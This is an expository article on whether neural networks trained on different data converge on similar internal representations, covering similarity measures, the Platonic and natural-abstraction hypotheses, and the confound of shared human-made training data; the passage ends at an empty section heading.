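# Testing Representational Convergence with Models Trained on Data Not Produced by Humans

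## Why test convergence on data that people did not make

A neural network is a computer program with many numbers that training adjusts in small steps, using a large collection of examples. Networks trained separately often organise their inputs in similar ways, and several studies report that the similarity grows as networks become more capable. This growth is usually called representational convergence. One explanation is that the world contains structure that any good learner will find. A summary variable that learners arrive at because of how the world is built, regardless of who collected their data, is a world-driven abstraction. Temperature is a candidate, since it sums up the motion of countless molecules in one number.

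Most of the comparisons behind the idea of representational convergence use text, captions and photographs, which makes them hard to interpret. For example, two language models, networks trained to predict text, might both place "dog" close to "wolf" and far from "jellyfish". They may agree because dogs and wolves are alike in ways that any learner would pick up, or because both models trained on text by people who already grouped the animals that way. Text alone can't show which explanation is right, which is why models trained on molecules, proteins, galaxies or simulated physics are of interest.

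### What two networks have in common to compare

When a network processes an input, each of its artificial neurons takes on some level of activity, and this activity is the network's representation of the input. Researchers usually record the activity of one layer as a list of numbers, one per neuron. This list, called an embedding, represents the input as a point in a space with one dimension per neuron. Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026) explains that in a language model, the point for "dog" lies fairly near those for "pet" and "furry" and further from the one for "molasses".

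Two networks' embeddings can't be compared entry by entry, because the twelfth neuron of one network has no reason to correspond to the twelfth neuron of the other, and the two layers may not even have the same number of neurons. Swapping two neurons within a layer, along with their connections, changes the embedding but leaves the network's outputs exactly the same. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, argue that much the same is true of rotating the whole space, since training from the usual kinds of random start favours no particular orientation. Shang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities*, compare the situation to two maps of one city drawn with different conventions for north, where a landmark can have different coordinates on each map even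 though both are right.

Rotating a network's representations doesn't change the distances between inputs. Kornblith and colleagues therefore proposed measuring how similar each pair of inputs is within each network, then comparing the two sets of similarities. Ilia Sucholutsky, a researcher at New York University, described this to Quanta Magazine as "measuring the similarity of similarities". Two models are similar in this sense to the extent that they arrange the same inputs in the same way relative to one another. Many papers call this "alignment".

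### Three measurements

The simplest score is neighbour overlap, which papers often abbreviate as MKNN, for mutual k-nearest neighbours. Take each input in turn, list its k nearest neighbours in model A and in model B, and count how many names appear on both lists. The average share over all inputs is the score:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{1}{nk}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|N_A(i)\cap N_B(i)\right|$$

Here n is the number of inputs, and N_A(i) is the set of the k inputs nearest to input i in model A. An invented example with five animals and k = 2 shows how the counting works. Each embedding is a single number, so the animals lie along a line.

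| Animal | Position in A | Position in B | Two nearest in A | Two nearest in B | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0 | 40 | wolf, cat | cat, wolf | 2 |
| Wolf | 1 | 30 | dog, cat | cat, dog | 2 |
| Cat | 3 | 36 | wolf, dog | dog, wolf | 2 |
| Salmon | 7 | 12 | cat, jellyfish | jellyfish, wolf | 1 |
| Jellyfish | 12 | 0 | salmon, cat | salmon, wolf | 1 |

Model B's raw positions run in the opposite direction and on a larger scale, but the lists share 8 of a possible 10 names, an overlap of 0.8. This is closer to chance than it may seem. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) prove in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that two unrelated models score k/(n − 1) on average, where n is the number of inputs and k is the number of neighbours. That is 0.5 for five animals and k = 2, but only about 0.01 for a thousand inputs and k = 10, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing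 both numbers.

Neighbour overlap ignores everything beyond the k nearest. Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, which Kornblith and colleagues brought into the comparison of networks, takes in every pair. For each model, one builds a table K whose entry for inputs i and j is the inner product of their embeddings: multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results. Centring comes next, which means subtracting averages so that every row and column of the table sums to zero. CKA then compares the two centred tables:

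$$\text{CKA}=\frac{\langle \bar K_A,\bar K_B\rangle}{\lVert \bar K_A\rVert\,\lVert \bar K_B\rVert}$$

The numerator multiplies matching entries of the two tables and adds up the products. Each term in the denominator is the square root of the sum of one table's squared entries. The survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) describes CKA as the cosine of the angle between the two centred tables, which ranges from 0 to 1.

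When each embedding is a single number, the CKA formula reduces to the squared correlation between the two columns of positions, which is 0.92 for the animals. Suppose the salmon and the jellyfish swap places in model B, so that the salmon sits at 0 and the jellyfish at 12. None of the neighbour lists changes, so the overlap stays at 0.8, but CKA falls to 0.61 because the jellyfish is no longer the animal furthest from the dog. Two models can therefore have similar nearest neighbours but different overall layouts, and much of the later dispute concerns this possibility.

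CKA is designed to ignore rotation and overall scale, but not uneven stretching, where some directions in the space grow and others shrink. Kornblith and colleagues kept it sensitive to stretching because a score that ignored every reversible linear change could not distinguish between two layers that each had at least as many neurons as there were test inputs, as wide layers often do.

The third measurement, the linear probe, looks at one model at a time. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, took the embedding h from some layer of a finished network and fitted a simple predictor on top of it:

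$$\text{softmax}(Wh+b)$$

W and b are the probe's adjustable numbers, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. For a quantity such as mass or energy, the probe is just a weighted sum of the embedding's entries plus a constant. Fitting the probe never changes the network, which is why Alain and Bengio liken probes to thermometers. In ResNet-50, a network that classifies photographs, their probes were wrong 99% of the time on the raw pixels and 31% of the time at the last block of layers. The pixels already contained the information about what a photograph showed, and the layers put it in a form that a simple predictor could use.

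A successful probe needs a comparison with an untrained network. On a small network for handwritten digits, Alain and Bengio found that layers with random settings already cut the probe's error from 8% to 2%. Success in two models also doesn't show that the models are similar, since each may hold the same quantity in a differently shaped space. Two models share coordinates, a stronger property, only if a predictor fitted on one model's embeddings works unchanged on the other's. The embeddings of the five animals fail that test despite their high scores. A predictor fitted on a model that places mammals near 0 will give wrong results on model B, where the jellyfish is at 0 and the dog at 40.

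### From random starts to pictures and captions

In an early systematic comparison, *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four image classifiers with the same design on the same labelled photographs, varying only the random numbers from which training began. The four were almost equally accurate, between 58.65% and 58.84%. To test whether they had reached that accuracy in the same way, the researchers recorded each neuron's responses to a set of test photographs and looked in a second network for the neuron whose responses correlated with them best. In the first layer, 17% of neurons had no counterpart with a correlation above 0.5. This share rose to 37%, 63% and 92% over the next three layers, then fell to 75% in the fifth.

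Small groups of neurons matched better than single ones. In the first layer, a weighted sum of about five neurons from one network could predict a neuron in another reasonably well. Li and colleagues suggest that one network might use six neurons to represent human faces and another might use five, so the two represent the same thing without their neurons matching one to one. They concluded that the networks shared small subspaces but not the particular axes within them. The evidence comes mainly from the first two layers, because the same predictors did poorly in higher layers, for reasons the researchers could not explain. Because all four networks had the same data, design and task, the experiment could show how repeatable learning is but not what makes it repeatable.

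If several models train on the same examples and the stronger ones come out more alike, they may only have learned the quirks of those examples better, as Quanta Magazine points out. Agreement between models trained on different datasets is better evidence that they have learned something beyond the data itself, and agreement across different kinds of data is better still. Kornblith and colleagues compared networks trained on two different image collections and found that their early layers were similar but their later layers were dissimilar.

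In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) used a local measure, neighbour overlap, to compare vision models with language models. They gave 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia to the vision models and the pictures' captions to the language models, treated each picture and its caption as one input, and compared each input's ten nearest neighbours. Language models that predicted text better shared more neighbours with the vision models. The overlap reached 0.16, so on average fewer than two of an input's ten neighbours were the same in both models. Chance would give about 0.01, or somewhat more because the researchers kept the best score from many pairs of layers. They left open whether 0.16 reflects strong agreement obscured by noise or weak agreement with large differences still unexplained. They also tried CKA and saw only a very weak trend. They defended the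 local measure by arguing that it may not matter exactly how far apart two models place an orange and Bill Gates.

The Platonic representation hypothesis, based on these and earlier results, holds that capable networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on one shared statistical model of reality. Gröger and colleagues calibrated the scores, correcting them for what shuffled, unrelated pairings would give, and proposed the weaker Aristotelian representation hypothesis, which holds that networks converge only on which inputs are neighbours. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) observe in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the Platonic hypothesis concerns the distances between all inputs, while the evidence for it concerns neighbours. They regard it as an open question whether networks converge on the whole arrangement.

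### The common-source confound

Both hypotheses describe what models have in common, but neither settles where it comes from. The human origin of the data matters to that question.

Suppose two witnesses report a fire, and each would report one with probability 0.8 if it happened and 0.2 if it did not. One report multiplies the odds of a fire by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and two independent reports multiply them by 16. If the second witness only heard the story from the first, the two reports together multiply the odds by just 4, even if the second witness is honest and there was a fire.

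The same reasoning applies to networks. Let W be the hypothesis that the structure of the world produces a certain arrangement of inputs in any good learner, and S the hypothesis that a shared source produces it. What an observed agreement contributes is the ratio

$$\frac{P(\text{agreement}\mid W)}{P(\text{agreement}\mid S)}$$

Two language models trained on much the same web pages are likely to agree under either hypothesis, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and even a perfect score would hardly favour W. Adding more models of the same kind does not help. This is the common-source confound, in which models may agree because they share data, ancestry or design, and not because of the world. W could still be true, since human descriptions of dogs depend heavily on what dogs are like, but the models cannot be counted as independent sources of evidence.

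The language models Llama, Gemma, Mistral and OLMo come from four different organisations, but all draw on web-scale collections such as Common Crawl and Wikipedia, as Shang and colleagues note in a study of 44 models. They call complete independence of training data "unattainable" at that scale, and describe how to separate the effects of shared data from those of shared world structure as an open question. Their best reply to the concern that shared data explains the agreement between models is that vision models trained on pixels also agree with language models trained on words. This rules out simple copying of text, but people chose what to photograph and, in the usual tests, also wrote the captions. Alexei Efros of the University of California, Berkeley, told Quanta Magazine that the Wikipedia pictures and captions used in such tests contained very similar information by design, whereas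 much of what people see is hard to put into words.

Shared mistakes give a rough idea of how much models can agree for reasons other than being right. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two language models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. The rate was about 60% among 71 models on one public leaderboard, where random choice among the wrong options would give a third, and 42% among 349 models on another, where chance would give 13%. It was higher for models that came from the same company or had the same underlying design, and for more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. One pair, sold by Google and a firm called Writer, gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although neither company has announced a connection, so an outsider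 cannot always tell which models share an ancestor. Some of the excess over chance may come from the questions, because models with unrelated training can choose the same wrong option if it is plausible enough.

Two further studies support this conclusion, though less strongly than their main figures suggest. Fukui (2026), in *The Digital Afterlife of Empires*, put 3,000 yes-or-no questions about writing systems to models from four companies and found 172 on which all four were wrong. With only two possible answers, models that are all wrong must give the same wrong answer, so the match between their answers adds no evidence. The direction of the errors is more informative, because the models credited scripts with features they lack about four times as often as they missed features the scripts have. Fukui attributes this to the text on which all four trained. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026)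 reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, and lists overlapping training data as the first possible cause. But the study defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for all three models, so an event that surprises everyone pushes all the errors in one direction. Even unrelated forecasters would therefore show some correlation. All three studies also examine answers rather than internal representations. They show that models from competing companies are unlikely to provide independent evidence, but they cannot determine how much of the similarity between embeddings is due to the world and how much to the source of the training data.

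### Data that could separate the explanations

A better test needs data for which a shared human source predicts little agreement between models. Quantum mechanics determines a molecule's energy, evolution produced the sequences of proteins, and galaxies emitted the light in telescope images, all without human involvement. With sequences generated by a formal rule or simulations of moving bodies, the researcher also knows the process behind the data and can check whether the structure that models share is the structure that generated their inputs. Imperial College London's *Imperial study finds AI models share a common "language" for materials* describes a comparison of seven interatomic potentials, which are networks trained on quantum-mechanical calculations to predict the energy of a set of atoms and the forces on them. Independent teams developed the seven networks, which all organised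 atomic environments in very similar ways.

People shaped all of these sources by deciding which molecules to calculate, where to point the telescope and which laws to simulate. Human provenance includes writing, labelling, selecting, measuring and encoding data, and it comes in degrees. Changing the data also doesn't remove the influence of shared model design. Huh and colleagues list as a limit of their argument that researchers often try to build systems that mimic human reasoning, which could also push models towards human-like representations. They add that their argument covers only systems trained for many tasks, and mention protein structure prediction as a narrow task where shortcuts might work better. Disagreement among specialised scientific models would therefore be stronger evidence against a general claim about all learners than against the Platonic hypothesis as they stated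 it.

The literature offers three views of convergence. Huh and colleagues defend the first, that better models grow alike because they capture more of the same reality. The second attributes convergence to shared sources and shared design. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), for example, ascribes the similarity that remains between trained language models to common architecture and common data statistics. The third, the Aristotelian view, is that models agree only on nearest neighbours. It concerns the extent of the agreement rather than its cause, so a researcher can hold it together with either of the other two.

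## The view that the world drives convergence

Huh and colleagues treat the world as a sequence of events, and every photograph, sentence or instrument reading as a partial record of those events. On their view, a network that models its records well enough also models the events behind them, so two good networks come to resemble each other because they are modelling the same events. They relate the idea to convergent realism, the philosophical position that science is getting closer to the truth. Nothing in this view requires the data to come from humans, so it should hold for data on molecules and galaxies as well as for captions. The arguments for it range from informal reasoning about training to theorems about what any two good predictors must share.

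### Three pressures on training

Each task that a network has to do well rules out some representations. If every new task ruled out half of the remaining representations, ten tasks would leave about one in a thousand. Huh and colleagues call this the multitask scaling hypothesis, and they treat additional training examples as further constraints of the same kind. To support it, they compared 78 vision models and found that those that did well on more of the tasks in a standard benchmark had similar representations, while the weaker models varied more. But this reasoning depends only on the number of tasks, not on where they come from. A thousand tasks that people set about objects they care about could narrow the options to a representation suited to human interests. Huh and colleagues compared all 78 models on photographs, so the similarity they found doesn't rule this out.

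The second pressure is size. A small network may be unable to express the best representation, so two small networks can settle on different approximations to it. Huh and colleagues expect larger networks to come closer to the best representation, and therefore to each other, even when their designs differ. This assumes that there is one best representation. *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (Ziyin and Chuang, 2025) studies a network simple enough to solve exactly, in which each layer only multiplies its input by a table of numbers. If one layer of such a network stretches its output tenfold in some direction and the next layer shrinks that direction tenfold, the network's answers stay the same, but the distances between inputs in the stretched layer change. Ziyin and Chuang show that almost all of the most accurate solutions fail to match one another for this reason,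 so accuracy alone can't produce convergence, however large the network.

Huh and colleagues' third pressure, a preference for simple solutions, could narrow the choice. Engineers create some of this preference deliberately, for example by penalising large weights, and some comes from the training process itself. Huh and colleagues suggest that the preference grows stronger as models get larger. To conclude that the simplest solution is a model of the world, they must also assume that the world is simple, and they support this assumption by appealing to scientists' belief that the fundamental laws of nature are simple.

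Ziyin and Chuang prove that a built-in preference can be strong enough to produce perfect agreement. Networks usually learn by stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights after each small batch of examples. The randomness of the batches has roughly the same effect as adding a penalty to the quantity that training minimises:

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell]+\eta\,\mathbb{E}\lVert\nabla\ell\rVert^2$$

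Here ℓ is the error on one example, ∇ℓ is how steeply that error changes as the weights change, and η is the size of each adjustment. Among equally accurate solutions, the penalty selects those in which every layer of one network matches every layer of the other, up to rotation and overall scale, even if the networks differ in width and depth. However, the two networks in the proof have a common source, because they learn the same target outputs from inputs that are reversible recodings of each other. The agreement in the proof also comes entirely from the training procedure, which most modern networks share. Common engineering may therefore produce the convergence that proponents of the simplicity argument attribute to the world. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) observe that universal behaviour has increasingly appeared as the field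 has grown and converged on best practices, a trend that fits either explanation.

### The natural abstraction hypothesis

John Wentworth, who works on the theory of agency, starts from physical systems instead of from training. His natural abstraction hypothesis, set out in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, claims that, for most systems, the information that matters far away is much smaller than a full description of the system, and that people's everyday concepts are summaries of that information. It also claims that a wide variety of minds will learn approximately the same summaries. In one of his examples, an experimenter can keep a sled's speed steady by controlling about a dozen variables out of billions. Wentworth adds in *Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* that something like this must be true fairly often for science to work the way it does.

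The success of science is better evidence for the first claim than for the second, because scientists all have human minds. Evidence from models trained on human data has a similar problem. As a comment under *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* points out, a learner that has to predict the English captions of pictures benefits from learning English-language abstractions, whether or not other minds would find them useful.

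### Natural latents and a biased coin

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, turn the hypothesis into mathematics. A latent variable, or latent, is a quantity that a model uses to explain its observations without observing it directly. Divide the observations into two parts, X₁ and X₂. A latent Λ is natural if it meets two conditions. The first, mediation, requires that the two parts be independent of each other once Λ is known:

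$$P(X_1,X_2\mid\Lambda)=P(X_1\mid\Lambda)\,P(X_2\mid\Lambda)$$

The second, redundancy, requires that either part alone be enough to work out Λ:

$$H(\Lambda\mid X_1)\le\varepsilon\quad\text{and}\quad H(\Lambda\mid X_2)\le\varepsilon$$

H is the entropy, the number of bits of uncertainty about Λ that remain after seeing one part. A fair coin flip has one bit of uncertainty. In the exact case, ε is zero, and Λ is a function of X₁ alone and also of X₂ alone.

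Suppose someone flips a coin 1,000 times, and the coin has a 60% chance of landing heads. The first 500 flips give 304 heads and the second 500 give 297, for estimates of 0.608 and 0.594. Either half typically estimates the bias to within about 0.022, and using all 1,000 flips reduces the error only slightly, to about 0.015. The bias is therefore approximately redundant between the halves.

We can check mediation by comparing two observers. The first treats every bias from 0 to 1 as equally likely, and so, before any flips, considers every number of heads from 0 to 500 equally likely in the second half. After seeing 304 heads in the first half, this observer expects about 304 in the second, give or take 15. The other observer knows that the bias is 0.6 and expects 300, give or take 11, regardless of the first half's result. The two halves are therefore related only through the bias.

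The total number of heads does not work as a summary, because the two halves are not independent given the total. Anyone who knows that there were 601 heads in all, and 304 in the first half, knows that the second half had exactly 297. An earlier post on the theory, *Natural Latents: The Math*, gives a similar example with a die and warns that the subtlest mistakes in using natural latents tend to come from details like this. The way the observations are divided also matters. A single flip gives little information about the bias, so the coin has a useful natural latent between two large batches of flips but not between two individual flips.

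Wentworth and Lorell expect temperature to be the natural latent for a gas that has settled to one temperature. A measurement of any moderately large region gives nearly the same temperature, and the chaotic motion of the molecules leaves distant regions with almost nothing else in common. An exact natural latent exists only if some quantity always has the same value in both parts of the system and the parts are otherwise independent. How often real systems come close to this is an empirical question.

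### When one agent's latent must be a function of another's

Suppose two agents, Alice and Bob, have each built a model of the same observations. Their latents may differ, but Wentworth and Lorell assume that both models make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, and that each agent's latent mediates between X₁ and X₂. They prove that, under these assumptions, Alice can be sure her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent he uses, if and only if hers is natural.

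The exact case has a short proof. If Alice's latent is natural, X₁ and X₂ each determine its value. Given Bob's latent, X₁ and X₂ are independent, yet the values they give for Alice's latent must always be equal. Two independent quantities can always be equal only if neither varies, so each value of Bob's latent allows just one value of Alice's. Conversely, Bob can use X₁ itself as his latent, because X₁ carries no further information about X₂ once it is known. For Alice's latent to be a function of Bob's in this case too, X₁ alone must determine it. The same holds for X₂, and these two requirements together are the redundancy condition.

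The result still holds approximately when there are small errors in mediation and redundancy. The remaining uncertainty about one latent, given the other, is at most the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of someone who flips a coin 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then repeats the process with the same coin. If all biases are equally likely initially, the second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first. The theorem then implies that knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that majority. An agent who tracks the bias can therefore nearly always work out the majority, and the exceptions are mostly coins that are close to fair.

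Noisy data may require a looser kind of redundancy, in which an agent who has seen one part of the data learns almost nothing more about the latent from the other part, even if neither part determines the latent. Lorell (2026), in *Redux*, used language models to find a computer-checked proof that every such latent has a strict counterpart with at most 1,771 times the total error. Further work soon reduced the factor to 96, which is still too large for most practical purposes. For a looser latent with a total error of 0.01 bits, it guarantees only that the strict counterpart's total error is at most 0.96 bits, nearly the uncertainty of a fair coin flip. Lorell's numerical experiments suggest that the true factor is close to 2.

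The assumption of equal predictions is harder to relax. In the discussion under the forum version of *Natural Latents*, one of the two researchers concedes that the theorem does not always hold when the agents' predictions only nearly match. A version based on Solomonoff induction, an idealised theory of prediction that favours short computer programs, does hold in that case. The agents must also divide the observations in the same way. A comment on *Natural Latents: The Math* suggests that location in space and time largely determines this division, because any agent's sensors and actuators are localised. That is plausible for a gas or a molecule, but less obviously so for a collection of web pages.

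### Recovering the hidden causes of data

Identifiability results describe when a network must recover the hidden causes of its data to do well at its training objective. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) expresses the Platonic hypothesis in these terms, as the claim that each kind of data comes from the same hidden variables through its own generating process, and that learning reverses that process, up to some transformation.

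Huh and colleagues work through one case, contrastive learning, in which a network learns to distinguish pairs of observations that occurred close together from pairs drawn at random. If the network f does this perfectly, the inner product of its embeddings of observations a and b is

$$\langle f(a),f(b)\rangle=\log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}+c$$

The fraction compares how often a and b occur together with how often they would by chance. For two colours that appear side by side four times as often as they would by chance, the logarithm is about 1.4. If every event produces exactly one observation of each kind, and no two events produce the same observation, then the frequencies are the same in pictures, words and any other record. Networks trained on different records therefore learn the same table of inner products, apart from the constant c.

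Centring removes the constant, so two such networks would have a CKA of 1 and a perfect neighbour overlap. The overlap between vision and language models is far lower, at 0.16. One reason is that captions break the one-to-one condition, since thousands of photographs fit "a dog on a beach". Huh and colleagues found that the overlap rose when they used more detailed captions, which is consistent with this explanation.

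A theorem from October 2026 shows that, under certain conditions, two joint-embedding predictive architectures learn the same representation apart from a rotation. These networks learn to predict the embedding of one view of a scene from the embedding of another. Xin Li (2026) examines the theorem's conditions in *Same-State Pairs Make One JEPA Proof of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis Vacuous*. Each view must determine the full state of the scene, which captions do not. There must also be a spectral gap, meaning that some features carry over from one view to the other clearly better than the rest, so training has a definite set to select.

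If both views show exactly the same state, every feature carries over perfectly and there is no gap. For a world with 60 states and embeddings with 8 dimensions, Li calculates that the equally good solutions form a 436-dimensional family, and rotation accounts for only 28 of those dimensions. Two networks could therefore both be optimal and still have nothing in common that a rotation would reveal. Pairs that link different states, such as successive moments in a simulation, can restore the gap because slowly changing features then carry over better than fast ones, but this has to be checked for each dataset. Even when networks agree up to rotation, they lack shared coordinates until someone works out the rotation. For 8 dimensions, that takes at least 8 suitably varied matched inputs when the embeddings contain no noise.

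*When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) restates and builds on a further theorem, which covers many language models and classifiers. These models give each possible output y its own vector g(y) and score it for an input x by the inner product of g(y) and the input's embedding f(x). Suppose two such models assign exactly the same probabilities to every output for every input, and the embeddings and output vectors vary in every available dimension, a condition known as diversity. Then a single reversible linear transformation converts one model's embeddings into the other's. GPT-2, an early language model, can easily meet the diversity condition because it has roughly 50,000 output vectors and at most a few thousand dimensions.

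These proofs show that structure can be recovered, but they leave the choice of coordinates open. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) therefore argues that identifiability fits structural realism better than Platonism. Structural realism is the position that a theory captures the relations between things and not their nature. This weaker reading is enough for an abstraction to be driven by the world, since two networks can both track the temperature of a gas without storing it in the same form.

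### Ideal learners and real ones

One objection is that these theorems describe perfect learners, and trained networks are imperfect. Nielsen and colleagues prove that two models can make arbitrarily close predictions, by the usual measure, and still have representations that no linear transformation would match. For example, suppose two classifiers give nearly all the probability to the right answer for every photograph, but one places cats next to dogs and the other places cats next to lorries. Their predictions barely differ, but their embeddings have different layouts. Nielsen and colleagues also found substantial differences between the representations of real classifiers that performed about equally well on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories.

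Wentworth and Lorell reply that limited learners tend to find natural latents for two reasons. A natural latent is the smallest variable that mediates between two parts of the world, in the sense that every other mediator contains its information. A system that predicts one part from the other, and can carry little information between them, will therefore tend to carry the natural latent. The natural latent is also the largest variable that each part determines on its own, so it suits a system whose conclusions must hold when some inputs are lost. They present both points as intuitions and have not proved them for neural networks. In the forum discussion, one of them described anyone who tries to apply the work directly to language models as "probably very deeply confused".

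Some experimental results support the reply. Nielsen and colleagues defined a stricter distance between models' predictions, which also accounts for how models rank unlikely answers, and proved that models close in this distance must have similar representations. In their tests on synthetic data, wider networks were closer in this distance and had more similar representations. Huh and colleagues compared the layout of colours that language models learn from text with a layout computed from which colours occur near each other in photographs. The two layouts were roughly the same, and both resembled how people perceive colour. Real learners can therefore come near the ideal result in at least one case, although people took the photographs and wrote the text.

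### What this view predicts for non-human data

If the world drives convergence, models should still agree when people did not write or label their training data. The coin theorem applies to any observations with the right structure, regardless of their source. Models of a gas should therefore agree about its temperature even if nobody has described that gas. But the view doesn't predict agreement about everything. Huh and colleagues expect the information shared by two kinds of input to limit how similar the models' representations can be, so a model that sees only the shapes of objects need not agree with another about their colours.

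Agreement should also grow with performance, since better models come closer to making the same predictions. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) propose a statistical explanation in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*. They treat each embedding as a combination of a signal common to all models, a bias from the model's design and training, and noise from limited data. More data reduces the noise, so the common signal makes up more of the embedding. In line with this, they found that language models and text-embedding models agree more about common words than about rare ones, and that the noise seems to halve when a word becomes four times as frequent. But the signal in their account consists of objects and their attributes, which models could learn as easily from human text as from the world. Agreement that grows with performance is therefore weak evidence that the world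 drives convergence, unless the data are independent of people.

Training sets with no examples in common provide a stricter test. Two people who flip the same coin on different days should estimate the same bias, and two networks trained on different samples from one physical process should learn the same variables. The samples must come from the same process, because two coins with different biases would give different estimates. Disjoint samples rule out shared memorisation as the cause of agreement, but the networks could still agree because their designs are similar or because of how both samples were selected.

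The most distinctive prediction of this view is that models should agree on the variables that govern the system, such as the energy of a simulated collision or the hidden symbols of a hierarchical grammar. Agreement is stronger evidence if nobody trained the models to output the variable. Interatomic potentials, for instance, learn from energies that people calculated, so finding energy in two of them shows little more than that training worked. Finding a variable that neither model was trained to output, but that both needed to predict something else, would be much harder to explain by shared labels.

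The arguments also predict different kinds of agreement. Huh and colleagues' contrastive argument implies that similarities between inputs match across models, which CKA and neighbour overlap can detect. The theorem about equal predictions allows one model's representation to be an unevenly stretched version of the other's, which lowers CKA but still lets a linear probe find the same quantities in both. Natural latents guarantee even less, because one agent's latent may be a complicated function of the other's, which a linear probe could miss. A low similarity score would therefore count against the contrastive argument but not against Wentworth and Lorell's theorem. An experiment would count against their wider hypothesis only if it showed that two capable models of a system with a known natural latent do not both contain that latent in any recoverable form.

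## The view that shared sources and shared design drive convergence

Two networks can arrange their inputs in similar ways without either having found structure in the world. They may have learned from the same text, share a design and training procedure, or look alike only on the inputs a researcher chose for the comparison. People who favour these explanations can accept that networks learn about the world, but they hold that the measured similarity would have appeared anyway and so is no evidence for world-driven abstractions.

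### Overlapping data and overlapping tasks

Networks trained on the same examples can learn the same quirks from them. In *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of networks on datasets of equal size and varied the fraction of examples the two datasets had in common. They used image classifiers, small language models and a variational autoencoder, which learns to compress images and reconstruct them. CKA rose with the overlap in nearly every case, even on test inputs from datasets that neither network had trained on.

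They also varied the task while keeping the images fixed. In one pair, one network learned to name the shape in each image and the other the digit. In another pair, both networks learned to name the shape, the digit and the colour. CKA tended to be higher when the two tasks shared more attributes. A network keeps the information its task requires, so whoever chooses the tasks partly determines what the networks have in common.

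These experiments do not show how far similarity falls when the training data come from separate sources. Both networks in each pair had the same design. Even when the two datasets in the overlap experiments shared no examples, they were halves of one collection, so the same people had chosen all the examples.

### How text can arrange the months in a circle

For text, researchers can say in some detail how a shared source produces a shared arrangement. Language models place the months of the year in a circle. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derive the circle from how often pairs of words appear near each other. They start from a table with one entry for each pair of words:

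$$M_{ij}=\frac{P_{ij}-P_iP_j}{\tfrac12\,(P_{ij}+P_iP_j)}\approx\log\frac{P_{ij}}{P_iP_j}$$

P_ij is how often words i and j occur close together, and P_i is how often word i occurs overall. Simple systems such as word2vec, which give each word a single embedding, in effect store the strongest patterns in this table.

An invented example with the four seasons shows how a circle arises. Suppose the table's entry is 1 for a season with itself, 0.4 for adjacent seasons and 0.1 for opposite ones. Multiplying the table by the pattern "winter 1, summer −1, the others 0" returns the same pattern scaled by 0.9. The pattern "spring 1, autumn −1, the others 0" is also scaled by 0.9. The alternating pattern, with winter and summer at 1 and spring and autumn at −1, is scaled by only 0.3. The remaining pattern gives all four seasons the same value, so it doesn't separate them. Using the two patterns scaled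 by 0.9 as coordinates puts winter at (1, 0), spring at (0, 1), summer at (−1, 0) and autumn at (0, −1), evenly spaced around a circle in calendar order.

Karkada and colleagues prove that a circle of this kind appears whenever the co-occurrence of words in a cycle depends only on the interval between them. A similar argument gives a curve for historical years and a map for place names. Their predictions closely matched word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and the internal representations of large language models. Co-occurrence also seems to produce hierarchies of concepts. In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) show that if words closer together in a family tree of concepts co-occur more often, the main directions of the embedding space will separate broad categories, such as plants and animals, before narrower ones, such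 as birds and fish. They found this order in word2vec and in Gemma 2B, a small language model from Google.

Any two learners that fit the pairwise statistics of English will therefore share these shapes. But Huh and colleagues' argument for the opposite view uses the same logarithm, so the two sides agree on this step and disagree about what produces the frequencies. One of Karkada and colleagues' own experiments is evidence that the world produces them. When they deleted every sentence that mentioned two months, the months still formed a circle in embeddings of moderate size. They explain that the time of year affects the frequency of many other words, and that these words are enough to fix the months' positions. But language models also arrange the days of the week in a circle, and the seven-day week is a human convention. The same mechanism can produce a circle from the Earth's orbit or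 from a human convention, so the shape doesn't show which of them a model has learned.

Co-occurrence is unlikely to be the full explanation in large models. *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* (2025) reports that models learning to connect words with descriptions of a scene use co-occurrence at first, but that their later progress departs from it. However, in a small study by Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, pairs of words on related topics clustered at every tested layer in two of four models, while pairs of near-synonyms did so in only one. That is what one would expect if models grouped words more by which words they appear with than by their meaning, although twelve pairs of each kind is limited evidence.

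### Networks that agree before they have learned anything

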